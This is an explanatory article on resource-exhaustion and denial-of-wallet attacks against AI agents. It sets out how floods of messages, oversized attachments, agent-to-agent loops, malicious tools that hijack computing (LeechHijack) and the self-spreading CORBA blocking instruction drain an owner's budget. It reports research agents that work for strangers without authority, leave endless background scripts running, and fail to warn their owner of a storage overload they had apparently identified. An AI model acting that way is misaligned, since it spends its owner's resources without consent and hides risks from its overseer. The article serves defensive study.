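# Resource-exhaustion attacks on AI agents, and how they differ from prompt injection

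## What is a resource-exhaustion attack on an AI agent?

A resource-exhaustion attack on an AI agent is an attempt to use up the money, tokens, computing time, storage or quota that the agent's owner provides for it. The attacker is an outsider who can send the agent content but has no authority over it. The attack can succeed even if the agent never leaks a secret or obeys the attacker, because ordinary work on the attacker's messages already uses the owner's resources.

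Suppose a stranger sends several hundred polite emails over a weekend to a personal assistant agent that watches an inbox. The emails ask routine questions, such as whether the owner is free on Thursday or whether a document arrived. The agent reads each one, checks the calendar when necessary, and sends a courteous, correct reply. On Monday the owner finds a charge from the model provider for all this work, which nobody wanted. This requires no software bug and no mistake by the agent.

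### What an agent consumes, and who pays

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model receives the conversation so far, requests a tool, gets the result back and uses it to plan the next step (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Persistent Billable State*). A tool is any function the software runs at the model's request, such as searching a calendar or sending an email. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting models to outside data and services.

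Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and providers bill by the token. Each request to the model is a model call, and the provider charges for all the input and output in that call. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. In the price table that Zhang and colleagues used, Mistral Small 4, a cheap model, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Input cached from an earlier call cost $0.015 per million tokens.

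The context, meaning all the text sent to the model in one call, includes the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the conversation history as well as the new message. Some agent software rebuilds that history itself and some leaves it with the provider, but Zhang and colleagues point out that both designs can carry earlier tool results into later billable input. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one trigger, such as an email, and it may take several model calls, so the bill for a forty-word email covers far more than forty words. Zhang and colleagues also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models, showing that the average context grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025.

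All of this uses the owner's resources. On a metered account it costs money, on a subscription it uses up a fixed allowance, and on the owner's own hardware it takes processor time and electricity. Some tools also charge separate fees. Sending an email costs the sender almost nothing, and the provider meters the agent's usage the same way no matter who set it to work.

An attack counts as resource exhaustion if it targets a limited resource of the agent or its owner, however the messages are worded. The most obvious target is money. Providers also limit how many requests or tokens an account may use in a given period, so a stranger who uses up that quota can lock the owner out without running up a large bill. An agent that handles mail one item at a time has finite computing time and a finite queue, so the owner's own request may wait behind two hundred of the stranger's. Attachments, logs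 and saved notes take up storage. If the agent asks its owner to approve replies, or sends a summary of each exchange, the flood also takes up the owner's attention, which the owner can't buy more of from a provider.

The definition includes the attacker's intent, which is hard for the target to detect. Two automatic responders that keep answering each other can drain an account as thoroughly as an attacker can. This is an accident, but the owner pays the same bill, and a defence that works by recognising malice will miss it.

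### Denial of service and denial of wallet

A denial-of-service attack overloads a system until its legitimate users cannot reach it. Denial of wallet is a resource-exhaustion attack that runs up the victim's bill instead of causing an outage. The idea is older than language models. Hoff wrote about "economic denial of sustainability" in cloud computing in a November 2008 blog post, which *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025) cites.

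The closest precedent comes from serverless computing, in which a developer uploads a function and the cloud platform runs it whenever an event triggers it. The platform starts as many copies as the traffic requires and bills for the time they run. A flood of requests that would have crashed a single fixed server instead causes the platform to add copies, and the function's owner pays for them. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as the "intentional mass, and continual, invocation of serverless functions" to the point of financial exhaustion. *Detection of Compromised Functions in a Serverless Cloud Environment* (2024) treats it as a denial-of-service attack in which the target is the cloud administrator's budget.

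Kelly and colleagues knew of no public case when they wrote, so their numbers come from an isolated test bed and published price lists. On the test bed, one machine with an old flooding tool triggered over 130,000 function runs in an hour, but a limit on requests from any single source contained the attack. They calculated that a slower attack from a thousand machines, each sending 2,000 requests an hour to a function that resizes images, would cost the owner roughly $40,000 in a month. Larger inputs also cost more, because the platform charges by time and shrinking an image 8,640 pixels wide took about forty times as long as shrinking one 540 pixels wide.

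Two of their observations carry over to agents almost unchanged. First, bills add up, so the attacker can work slowly enough to resemble ordinary traffic. Second, as Kelly and colleagues noted, timeouts and throttling turn denial of wallet into denial of service, because the function stops serving legitimate users once it reaches the limit. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for agents, where the attack can interrupt the owner's task if the session has a budget, and the cost keeps growing if it doesn't. In the inbox case, a spending cap (a limit, enforced by software outside the model, that stops further model calls once a set cost is reached) would protect the owner's money on Saturday but leave the owner without an assistant on Sunday.

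The analogy is weaker in that an agent's workload is harder to predict. A serverless function does much the same job each time, and its developer can limit that job in advance by, say, refusing images above a certain size. The work an agent does on a message depends on what the model does after reading it. One email may take a single model call and the next one twenty, and the owner cannot predict the number from the email's length.

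Writers on agents use "denial of wallet" in different senses. Zhang and colleagues apply it to attacker-controlled tool results that stay in the context and that the provider bills again on every later call. The security company Forcepoint, whose work SC Media reported, applies it to a high volume of requests sent with a compromised key. The broader sense, any attack whose damage is the victim's bill, also covers the polite emails.

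### Where the standard catalogues put it

One of the catalogue entries below depends on the term prompt injection, which means content from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its owner. In direct prompt injection, the person talking to the model types that content. In indirect prompt injection, the content is in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. The standard MCP example, according to *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), is malicious text in a tool's description or in the data the tool returns.

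OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, files resource exhaustion under "unbounded consumption". *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* is the last of ten entries in its list of risks for applications built on language models. It describes a weakness in the application, which "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being a run of the model. The entry covers floods of input, oversized input, unusually demanding queries and denial of wallet. It also covers model extraction, in which someone collects enough of a model's output to train a copy. Extraction exploits the same missing limits, but its aim is to steal the model, so the category is wider than resource exhaustion. The word "users" also fits a chatbot better than an agent that reads an inbox, since the stranger in the opening case never opened the application.

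In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications, in which unbounded consumption rose to sixth place. Prompt injection stayed first, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. SC Media quotes a passage from the new edition about long-running sessions, in which the cost per turn climbs from roughly $0.001 at the start to about $0.50 by turn 100, while no single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit.

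The rise from tenth to sixth is good evidence that practitioners worry more about runaway consumption than they did, but weak evidence about how often outsiders cause it on purpose. In the formal announcement from OWASP (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said that the project had tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, which is better than a poll. But the rank reflects priority and doesn't measure how many attacks occur. In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said that the experts and the incident record agreed most clearly on a different risk, excessive agency.

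MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, takes the attacker's side of the matter. Its ATLAS catalogue sorts attacks on AI systems by what the adversary does. The general entry, MITRE's *Cost Harvesting*, covers adversaries who push a victim's AI services beyond normal operating capacity in order to raise their cost, and it has three subdivisions:

- MITRE's *Excessive Queries* is flooding: a great many requests, each of them normal or simple. The entry mentions pay-per-use billing, and also the delays and queues that legitimate users then suffer.
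- MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* covers fewer but costlier inputs, such as very long texts, demands for very long answers, or problems that need a lot of reasoning. It includes "sponge examples", inputs that researchers designed to maximise a model's energy use and response time. MITRE notes that this may be harder to detect and block than a flood.
- MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption* covers attacks that push an agent into needless and expensive tool calls, through prompt injection or through poisoned tool data.

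The weekend of emails belongs under excessive queries, though the fit is loose. The stranger sends emails rather than queries to an AI system, and the agent's own software turns each email into one or more model calls. A patient attacker could also double an owner's monthly bill without exceeding the service's normal capacity, which the general entry, read literally, would not cover.

### Stolen keys and hijacked computing

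Two other crimes leave the victim with a bill for AI use, and reports of them often appear alongside denial of wallet.

The first is theft of access, for example through a stolen API key, the secret string that tells the provider which account to charge. Sysdig's researchers coined the term "LLMjacking", which the company's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* uses to mean gaining illegal access to someone else's language model, most often with stolen credentials. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a small start-up whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

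These real-world cases show how fast a metered account can lose money once someone else controls the calls, but they don't show that an outsider can cause the same loss by writing to an agent. A thief with a stolen key can make calls without an agent, and the owner can end the theft by revoking the key. In the inbox case, the owner's own software made every call on the bill using the owner's own key, so there is no stolen key to revoke.

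The second crime is hijacked computing, in which the attacker makes the victim pay for work the attacker wants done. The familiar form is cryptocurrency mining on other people's machines, which MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* lists first. *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for agents that uses a malicious MCP tool. The tool does what it advertises, but occasionally adds an unrelated task to the result it returns. The agent treats the task as part of its job and solves it. At the next call, the tool collects the answer and returns the proper result, and the agent continues its owner's work.

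Laboratory tests of this attack on four models used exam questions in place of the attacker's workload. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The agent carried out the extra task in 77.25% of attempts on average, and the task cost about 18.62% as much as an ordinary request. Some hijacked runs used fewer tokens than normal ones because the agent happened to take a shorter route through the owner's task. With Gemini on one set of tasks, normal runs averaged 78,106 tokens and hijacked runs averaged 71,965.

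A hijacker wants that low overhead because an owner who notices nothing leaves the tool installed. Someone who floods an inbox has no use for the computing and gains only from the victim's loss. Kelly and colleagues expected the motive for denial of wallet to be close to sabotage. In their example, a company sends fake traffic to a rival start-up, which pays for the computing, mistakes the traffic for growth and invests because of it before the traffic stops.

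## How does a flood of ordinary messages drain an agent's budget?

When an agent reads a message from a stranger, most of the text its owner pays to process predates the message. The documentation for OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a personal assistant agent on its owner's machine, shows how this happens.

### From message to bill

OpenClaw connects an agent to chat services such as Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. A long-running process called the gateway receives incoming messages. According to OpenClaw's *Messages*, the gateway first works out which conversation, or session, each message belongs to. It drops duplicates that a chat service redelivers after a lost connection, but a sender who deliberately repeats the same text starts another turn.

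The software then assembles the context. OpenClaw's *Token use and costs* lists what goes in on every run, including descriptions of the agent's tools, a list of its skills (installable packages of instructions for particular jobs), the time, and files of the owner's standing instructions and long-term notes. Those files alone can come to 60,000 characters, or about 15,000 tokens at the usual four characters per token. Tool descriptions take up space even if the agent never uses the tools. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts the definitions for its browser tools at about 6,600 input tokens per request. The software also adds the session's history and the new message, which for a forty-word email is perhaps sixty tokens.

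The model then writes a reply or requests a tool. Each tool request adds a model call, because the software sends the whole context back along with the tool's result. A turn with three calendar lookups in a row therefore takes four model calls. Anthropic also charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and bills the search results as input, both during the turn and in later turns. When the model finishes, the software sends the reply and adds the exchange to the history, so the context is slightly longer for the next message in that session.

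*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured what ordinary requests cost in a full OpenClaw installation. The paper studies an attack hidden in a skill, and these requests were its baseline without the attack. The researchers ran them in fresh sessions on their own accounts with real billing. The table gives the medians from these runs. Input figures are totals across all model calls in a request. Costs use July 2026 list prices with no discount for cached input, so they are upper bounds. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

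| Model | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per request | Cost of 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 343 | $0.187 | $187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 267 | $0.019 | $19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 719 | $0.008 | $8 |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, input accounts for about 97% of the cost. A short email of sixty tokens would be 0.1% of that input, so whether the stranger writes two lines or ten makes almost no difference to the bill.

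Ignoring a message also costs the owner almost as much as answering it. OpenClaw lets an agent end a turn silently, but the model has to process the context first, which accounts for nearly all of the cost. Telling the agent to ignore strangers saves only the price of a few hundred output tokens and perhaps a tool call.

The choice of model matters far more. DeepSeek V4 Flash processed almost as many input tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.6 for about one twenty-fourth of the price. Gemini cost less partly because its input was less than a quarter as long as Claude's. Anthropic has since cut its prices, and the Sonnet 4.6 request would cost about $0.125 at Claude Sonnet 5.5 rates.

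These baselines come from one version of one program with its standard tools, so another agent's fixed context could be much smaller or larger. Notebookcheck's *From hype to wallet drain* relays a larger case from February 2026, in which an OpenClaw user reported on X that a routine automatic check sent about 120,000 tokens to a Claude Opus model, mainly to find out whether it was daytime yet. Each check cost about $0.75. This is a single user's post, but as in the measurements, the question itself added almost nothing to the cost.

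### What the history adds

Dong and colleagues started each request in a fresh session. In an ongoing session, the agent also uses up budget by processing all the earlier exchanges again with each new message.

Let B be the fixed context in tokens (including the new message, for simplicity), and let m be the number of tokens that each exchange adds to the history. The first message costs B tokens of input. The second costs B + m, the third B + 2m, and so on. For n messages in one shared session, with one model call each, the sum is:

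**cumulative input = nB + m·n(n − 1)/2**

The first term grows in proportion to the number of messages. The second grows with roughly the square of that number, so twice as many messages produce about four times as much billed history. Zhang and colleagues derive the same expression for tool results that accumulate within a session.

If an agent has a fixed context of 60,000 tokens, close to the Claude baseline, and each exchange adds 500 tokens, a stranger who sends 200 messages makes it process 12.0 million tokens of fixed context and 9.95 million tokens of history. At $3 per million tokens, the input price of Claude Sonnet 4.6, this would cost about $66. Sending 400 messages would cost about $192, nearly three times as much, because the total history exceeds the total fixed context from around the 240th message.

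These sums are calculated, not measured, and they leave out output and the discounts for cached input. They are too low in one respect, because the Claude baseline is a total over every model call in a request, and each call would include the history again. If a turn takes two calls, the history in the 200-message example doubles to 19.9 million tokens and the bill rises to about $96.

If the software gives each message its own fresh session, the second term disappears. The same 200 messages then use 12.0 million tokens, which cost $36, and the 400th message costs no more than the first.

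OpenClaw uses both designs, depending on how the message arrives. According to OpenClaw's *Session management*, direct messages from all chat services share one session by default, while each group chat has its own. Webhooks, which notify one service of an event in another, also get isolated sessions, and OpenClaw receives Gmail messages through one. OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub*, a community guide, describes an isolated run for each email, followed by a summary sent to the main session. Because only the summaries accumulate, usage grows almost linearly with the number of emails, whereas it grows quadratically with the number of direct chat messages.

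OpenClaw advises owners to separate direct messages by sender if several people can write to the agent, because one person's messages could otherwise become visible to another. This setting can also lower the bill. If ten strangers send twenty messages each, separate sessions reduce the history term from 9.95 million tokens to 950,000. The setting helps much less against one persistent stranger, whose 200 messages still accumulate in a single session, though no longer in the owner's.

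In a shared session, the flood also makes the owner's later work more expensive. After 200 messages, the history holds 100,000 tokens. Every later model call in that session includes them, which adds $0.30 per call on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without caching. OpenClaw doesn't reset sessions automatically by default. An owner can set a reset after a period of inactivity, but incoming chat messages count as activity, so a stranger can prevent the reset by continuing to send them. A daily reset avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on inactivity.

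In OWASP's illustration, the cost per turn also grows, but from a much lower start, rising from roughly $0.001 to about $0.50 by turn 100. If the rise is steady, the hundred turns cost about $25 in total, so several such sessions would be needed to reach the "hundreds of dollars" in the passage that SC Media quotes. At $3 per million tokens, $0.001 buys only about 330 tokens, so this session starts with almost no fixed context and gains about 1,700 tokens per turn. The OpenClaw example starts at $0.18 and reaches only $0.33 by turn 100. OWASP's numbers fit a bare chatbot whose conversation fills up with documents better than they fit a personal assistant, which is expensive from its first message.

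### How caching changes the sum

Model providers can store the results of processing a piece of text and charge less when the same text is sent again soon after. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that, for Claude models, the provider checks whether the beginning of each new request exactly matches that of a recent one. It charges a low rate for the part that matches and the usual rate or slightly more for the rest. Caching works well when a growing conversation follows an unchanged set of tools and instructions, because each request begins with nearly all of the previous one.

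By default, the stored text expires after five minutes, and each use restarts that period at no charge. Storing text costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price on most Claude models, and less on the newest ones. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, new input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.10.

In a real installation reported by Dong and colleagues, 51,480 of the 60,593 input tokens in the Claude baseline came from the cache. If all of those were reads at $0.30 per million, caching cut the cost of the request from $0.187 to about $0.048, or from $187 to $48 for a thousand such requests.

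Caching can reduce the cost of a flood even more in a shared session. If each of the 200 messages arrives within five minutes of the one before, nearly all the input in the $66 example comes from the cache, and the cost falls to about $7. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, it falls from $44 to less than $3. Caching doesn't remove the quadratic term, but it lowers the cost enough that an owner may not notice the term for a long time.

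The saving depends on the pace of the messages. If they arrive six minutes apart, the stored text expires before each new message, and the owner pays to store the whole context again. The 200 messages then take twenty hours and cost about $82, more than eleven times the cost of the quick flood and more than they would cost with caching turned off. The Notebookcheck case appears to show this effect. Its automatic checks ran every half hour, and storing 120,000 tokens at $6.25 per million, the storage price for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, costs exactly $0.75.

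Owners can instead choose a one-hour cache lifetime, but storing text then costs twice the normal input price. OpenClaw can also trim a session after its cache expires, so there is less text to store again.

A burst of messages can miss the cache too. Stored text becomes available only after the model begins its first response, so if a dozen emails open a dozen separate sessions at once, the operator may be charged full price for the same instructions in each one.

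Some providers charge a higher rate for long requests. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model for high-volume work, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for requests of up to 100,000 tokens. Above that length, the entire request is charged at $0.50 per million, and cached tokens count towards the threshold. In the running example, if one call carries all 60,000 tokens of fixed context, the history pushes requests past 100,000 tokens after about eighty messages. The flood then costs about $8.40 without caching, compared with $2.20 if the lower rate applied throughout. OpenAI also charges more for the whole request above 272,000 input tokens on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so OpenClaw keeps requests to those models below that length unless the owner decides otherwise.

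### Summaries, merged messages and attachments

Software can also shorten the history. OpenClaw's *Compaction* describes a process, on by default, that replaces older exchanges with a summary when a session nears the model's context limit. The cost per message then stops rising, so the flood's total cost grows linearly.

The history may take many messages to reach the limit, however. OpenClaw allows Claude Sonnet 4.6 a context of a million tokens, which the history would fill after about 1,880 messages at 500 tokens per exchange. A single call near that limit costs almost $3 at full price. With the 272,000-token budget for GPT-5.6, the history fills up after about 420 messages, so automatic summarising would not start during the 200-message flood on either model. An owner who notices the flood can trigger a summary earlier by hand.

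Cutting history sooner saves money but can damage the agent's work. Zhang and colleagues reran tasks with two providers, keeping the full history of tool results, deleting it, or compressing it by fixed rules. Keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21.2% to 35.9%, even after caching discounts. On twelve tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with compressed history completed ten with one provider and eleven with the other, while agents with deleted history completed only two with each. The sessions involved tool use rather than floods of messages, so the percentages don't apply to an inbox, but the results suggest that compression can avoid much of this extra cost while keeping the information the agent needs to finish its task.

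Merging messages saves more than shortening them, because one turn needs only one copy of the fixed context. OpenClaw can hold a text message briefly and combine it with others that the same sender writes in quick succession. On Telegram it waits 300 milliseconds by default, and on most other services it doesn't wait unless the owner sets a delay. If a message arrives while the agent is already working, OpenClaw adds it to the current run by default. Another setting collects waiting messages into one later turn, although messages from Discord and Telegram stay separate.

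If merging turns the 200 messages into twenty turns of ten, and each turn adds 5,000 tokens to the history so that nothing is lost, total input drops from 21.95 million tokens to 2.15 million and the uncached cost drops from $66 to about $6. Merging helps against a burst but not against a stranger who writes every six minutes, a pace at which the five-minute cache also expires between messages.

Attachments are the main exception to the rule that the message itself hardly affects the cost. OpenClaw processes them immediately instead of holding them for merging, and they can be very large. Anthropic estimates that an average web page takes about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte PDF research paper about 125,000, twice the fixed context in the running example. Reading that paper once costs $0.25 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's full price, and if the text stays in the history, the owner pays for it again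 on later calls.

Software limits can contain this. On models with a context of at least 200,000 tokens, OpenClaw cuts the result to 64,000 characters, or about 16,000 tokens, when an agent opens a file with a tool. Even with this limit, twenty messages that each add 16,500 tokens to a shared session produce 3.1 million tokens of billed history, compared with 95,000 for twenty short exchanges.

### Fixed allowances and the sender's costs

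On a flat-rate subscription, a flood uses up the owner's allowance instead of adding to the bill. Subscriptions commonly limit use within a set period, and OpenClaw can show how much of that quota remains for Claude, OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and several other services. Dong and colleagues note that such a drain can exhaust the quota before a task finishes and disrupt the normal work that follows. As with a spending cap, the owner avoids extra charges but can't use the agent until the quota renews.

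The sender spends much less. Repeating the same few sentences requires no model. A sender who wants a thousand different emails can use a cheap model, which needs only a short prompt and none of the victim's fixed context. At Claude Haiku 5.5's prices, writing a thousand sixty-token emails from hundred-token prompts would cost about four cents. If the victim's agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering them costs about $48 with caching and up to $187 without, or roughly 1,200 to 4,700 times as much. If it runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the ratio is at most about 200. These ratios exclude what the sender spends on accounts and on getting past spam filters.

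A $187 loss is small for a company, so the ratio overstates the danger there, but the same loss would matter to someone running an assistant on a personal credit card. To do serious damage with ordinary short messages, a sender needs either tens of thousands of them or a long shared session on an expensive model. A flood of that size is much easier to notice than polite emails sent over a weekend.

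## What happened when researchers overloaded running agents, and has it happened elsewhere?

The figures so far describe single requests and totals calculated from them. Studying how a running agent behaves under load requires one that strangers can write to for days. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler et al. (2026) ran six such agents in February 2026 and asked colleagues to try to break them.

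Each agent ran OpenClaw around the clock on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage. It had an email account, files for long-term memory, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run commands on its machine. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents answered routine emails on their own and referred suspicious ones to their owners. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers sent the agents ordinary and hostile requests, often with no authority over the agent they were writing to.

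OpenClaw's security advice warns against this arrangement. It treats an agent as one person's assistant and tells owners to keep untrusted people out of channels such as Discord. The researchers deliberately ignored that advice and lifted the limits on tools, so a careful owner would avoid some of what follows. Email is harder to close off because anyone who knows the address can write to it.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for counterexamples, as security testers do when they try to break into a system. A single counterexample proves that a failure can happen, and they say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. Their two cases about resources involve four agents and a small number of requests, far too few to estimate how often such an attack would work.

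### Ten emails and a full mail server

In the fifth case study, a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira, the two Claude agents, to remember all their conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added to it after every exchange, while their owner watched storage use on the server rise. She then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 MB. After the tenth, the mail server stopped working. According to Shapira and colleagues, neither agent warned their owner about the growing load on the server.

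The emails exhausted storage rather than tokens. Ten attachments of that size total about 100 MB, or half a percent of an agent's 20 GB disk, so the storage that filled up was probably in the mail system, not on the agent's machine. The researchers monitored storage and did not report how many tokens the emails used.

The attachments would have filled the mailbox even if no agent had been reading it. The memory file did depend on the agent, which needed only one polite request to start writing to its owner's disk after every later message. But text takes up little space. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, or about 2 kilobytes, the file would need about 50,000 exchanges to match the size of the ten attachments. The file could cost more in tokens than in storage, because an agent that rereads it before each reply processes the whole history again, even if its software opens a fresh session for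 every email.

The researcher stopped there because email was her only channel to the agents. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an attacker could ask an agent to delete the emails and keep enlarging the memory file, but they did not try it. The project's index of raw logs also lists a Discord entry from February 4 titled "Doug identifies email attachment DoS vector". If the title is accurate, one of the agents described this weakness in a chat channel, which makes ignorance of the risk a less likely explanation for the lack of a warning to the owner.

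### Four attempts to start a loop

In the fourth case study, a person kept two of the Kimi agents, Ash and Flux, writing to each other by stepping in every few messages. The exchange seemed endless, and the agents' owner panicked and took Flux down. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. An outsider made four requests over Discord, each more likely than the last to keep the agents busy.

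| Request | What the agents did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ash should watch its files until nothing changes | Found one changed file and checked again at growing intervals | Ash stopped after about three minutes |
| Ash should record the time of each check in a file and monitor that same file | Wrote two background scripts and reported that the setup was complete | The scripts had no stopping condition |
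| Ash should compare notes with Flux | Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and posted its source code | Flux ended the conversation after about six minutes |
| Ash and Flux should reply to each other's messages with thoughts and a new question | Designed a protocol for working together and saved it as a skill | The agents stopped after about an hour |

All three tasks that kept a model running ended without the owner's help. The scripts from the second attempt kept running, but they used only processor time and disk space. They made no model calls, so they didn't add to the token bill. When the outsider asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later. It still left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

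During the relay, Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Such a job can use tokens every time it runs. Shapira and colleagues report that the agents shut down their relay jobs, but also describe this one as having no end, so it isn't clear whether it was among the jobs that stopped. According to the paper, scheduled jobs often failed to run until the researchers upgraded OpenClaw on February 10, two days after the relay. The same request might therefore have had a different result on the later version.

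Shapira and colleagues conclude that every attempt consumed a disproportionate amount of computing. Their account of the first attempt doesn't support this, since three minutes of checking at growing intervals is a sensible way to do what the outsider asked. The evidence for concern comes from the other three attempts, mainly the relay, in which one short instruction from someone with no authority set two of the owner's agents to work for an hour on a project the owner had not requested.

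Ash refused more than fourteen attempts to slip it disguised commands, including encoded text, instructions inside images and fake claims of authority, according to Shapira's project page. The relay request used no disguise, so a filter that looks for signs of deception would have found none. Whether the request still counts as prompt injection depends on how one defines the term.

In the second case study, agents carried out file operations, web requests and other chores for almost anyone who asked, as long as the task didn't look harmful. Shapira and colleagues point out that, at a minimum, such requests use the owner's tokens on work that doesn't benefit the owner.

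### Nine days or one hour?

Published accounts of the relay differ on its length. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that it had lasted nine days or more and used about 60,000 tokens "at the time of writing", and that it continued for over a week before the owner intervened. The current version reports that it lasted about one hour on February 8, until the agents ended it themselves, and gives no token count. Secondary accounts that mention nine days are repeating the first version.

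The most likely explanation is that the team checked its text against its logs. In an email of February 22, Wendler proposed having Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, compare the case studies with the records. According to a page of suggested corrections to *Agents of Chaos*, the errors it lists were found through this kind of proofreading. Nine days is also exactly the time from February 8 to February 17, when the study ended according to the project page. The team may have assumed in the first draft that the conversation was still going because nobody had recorded its end. This is an inference from the dates, but the one-hour figure is more reliable either way because it matches the log entries that the project links to.

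In the original version of the case, two agents drained their owner's account for more than a week and only a human could stop them. In the corrected version, they ran for about as long as a meeting and then stopped on their own. Shapira's project page still lists the case as "The Infinite Loop", though that title fits the leftover scripts better than the conversation.

Even before the correction, 60,000 tokens looked too low for all the billed work of two agents over nine days, since a single ordinary request used about that much input in the Claude baseline. The figure may have counted only the text of the conversation. For example, if the agents exchanged 200 messages of 300 tokens each, the text would total 60,000 tokens. If each reply took one model call with a fixed context of 13,000 tokens, about the smallest baseline that Dong and colleagues found, the formula from the previous section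 gives 2.6 million tokens of fixed context and 6.0 million tokens of history. The billed input would then be over 140 times the published figure. These message counts are invented, and neither version of the paper contains enough information to work out the relay's actual cost.

### Loops without an attacker

The same study produced a loop by accident. One owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, because the instruction didn't define when an email was finished. The researchers first had the agent devise its own way of tracking replies, then, after several days of adjusting the instruction, restricted it to unread messages. OpenClaw's default timer wakes the agent every half hour, so a single email could in principle draw 48 replies a day.

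The fault here was in the instruction, and one ordinary email could trigger it, even if the sender meant no harm. It would be worse if the sender also used an agent with the same fault, since each agent's reply would reach the other as a new message. Loops between agents have also occurred outside this study. Shapira and colleagues cite Cemri and colleagues (2025), who found circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals across seven frameworks for building groups of agents.

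Another case shows why an agent's decision to stop responding doesn't help much. A researcher pressed Ash over a privacy violation until it agreed to leave the Discord server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, yet it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its processing, and Shapira and colleagues note that even an agent with perfect judgement would fail without such a mechanism.

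Faults in the surrounding software can cause the same drain without any exchange of messages. agent.ceo's *How Two Bugs Made Our CEO Agent Relaunch Every 2 Seconds* describes a failure in the company's top agent, which reads the inbox and assigns work to the other agents. Two bugs together caused the software to start a new session every two seconds, or 43,200 a day. The agent never got far enough to read its inbox, and the agents below it sat idle. This is the company's own account of an accident, not evidence of attacks, but it shows that the loss can reach well beyond one agent when others depend on it.

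### Blocking messages that spread between agents

The relay needed a request to both agents, but in *CORBA* ("contagious recursive blocking attack"), Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that starts with one agent and spreads to the rest by itself. The attacker gives one agent an instruction that makes it repeat the instruction as its output. That output goes back to the agent, which keeps it stuck, and to every agent it can write to, which blocks them in the same way. An agent counts as blocked once it produces only that instruction.

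This was a controlled experiment on simulated groups of agents, with no owners, inboxes or real tasks. Zhou and colleagues built groups of three, five and ten agents with AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and ran each configuration ten times with a randomly chosen starting agent. For comparison, they also tested a simpler instruction from earlier research that tells an agent to repeat its last action many times and get others to do the same. The table shows the average share of agents blocked in groups of ten whose members all shared one conversation.

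| Model | AutoGen, CORBA | AutoGen, simpler attack | Camel, CORBA | Camel, simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 52% | 92% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 44% | 54% | 53% |

CORBA, the spreading attack, is much more effective than the simpler attack with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 Turbo. In groups of five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents on AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22% of the agents, while the simpler attack blocked 74%. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this result. A weaker model may fail to copy the instruction accurately enough to pass it on, but that is a guess.

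The difference is more consistent when each agent can write only to certain neighbours. Zhou and colleagues arranged the agents in chains, rings, trees, stars and random networks. CORBA blocked 57% to 98% of them, compared with 32% to 82% for the simpler attack, and did better in every pairing of model and network. Its effect peaked after about four to eight rounds of messages. In a separate test with six agents talking freely, nearly all were stuck within 20 rounds.

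Automatic checks rarely caught the attack. A GPT-4o model monitoring the conversation for harmful content intercepted less than a quarter of the attacks, because the blocking instruction is a request to repeat a message and contains nothing dangerous. A test for unnatural wording did no better, because the instruction reads almost exactly like normal text.

Unlike the Ash and Flux case in *Agents of Chaos*, CORBA was tested in repeated trials, which show that one message can block most of a group of agents. Its percentages count blocked agents, so they show how far and how fast the block spread, but not how long it lasted, how many tokens it used or how much money it cost. The models tested are also several generations old. A current model might recognise the pattern and stop, as the Kimi agents did after an hour, or it might follow the instruction more faithfully, as GPT-4 did compared with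 GPT-3.5 Turbo.

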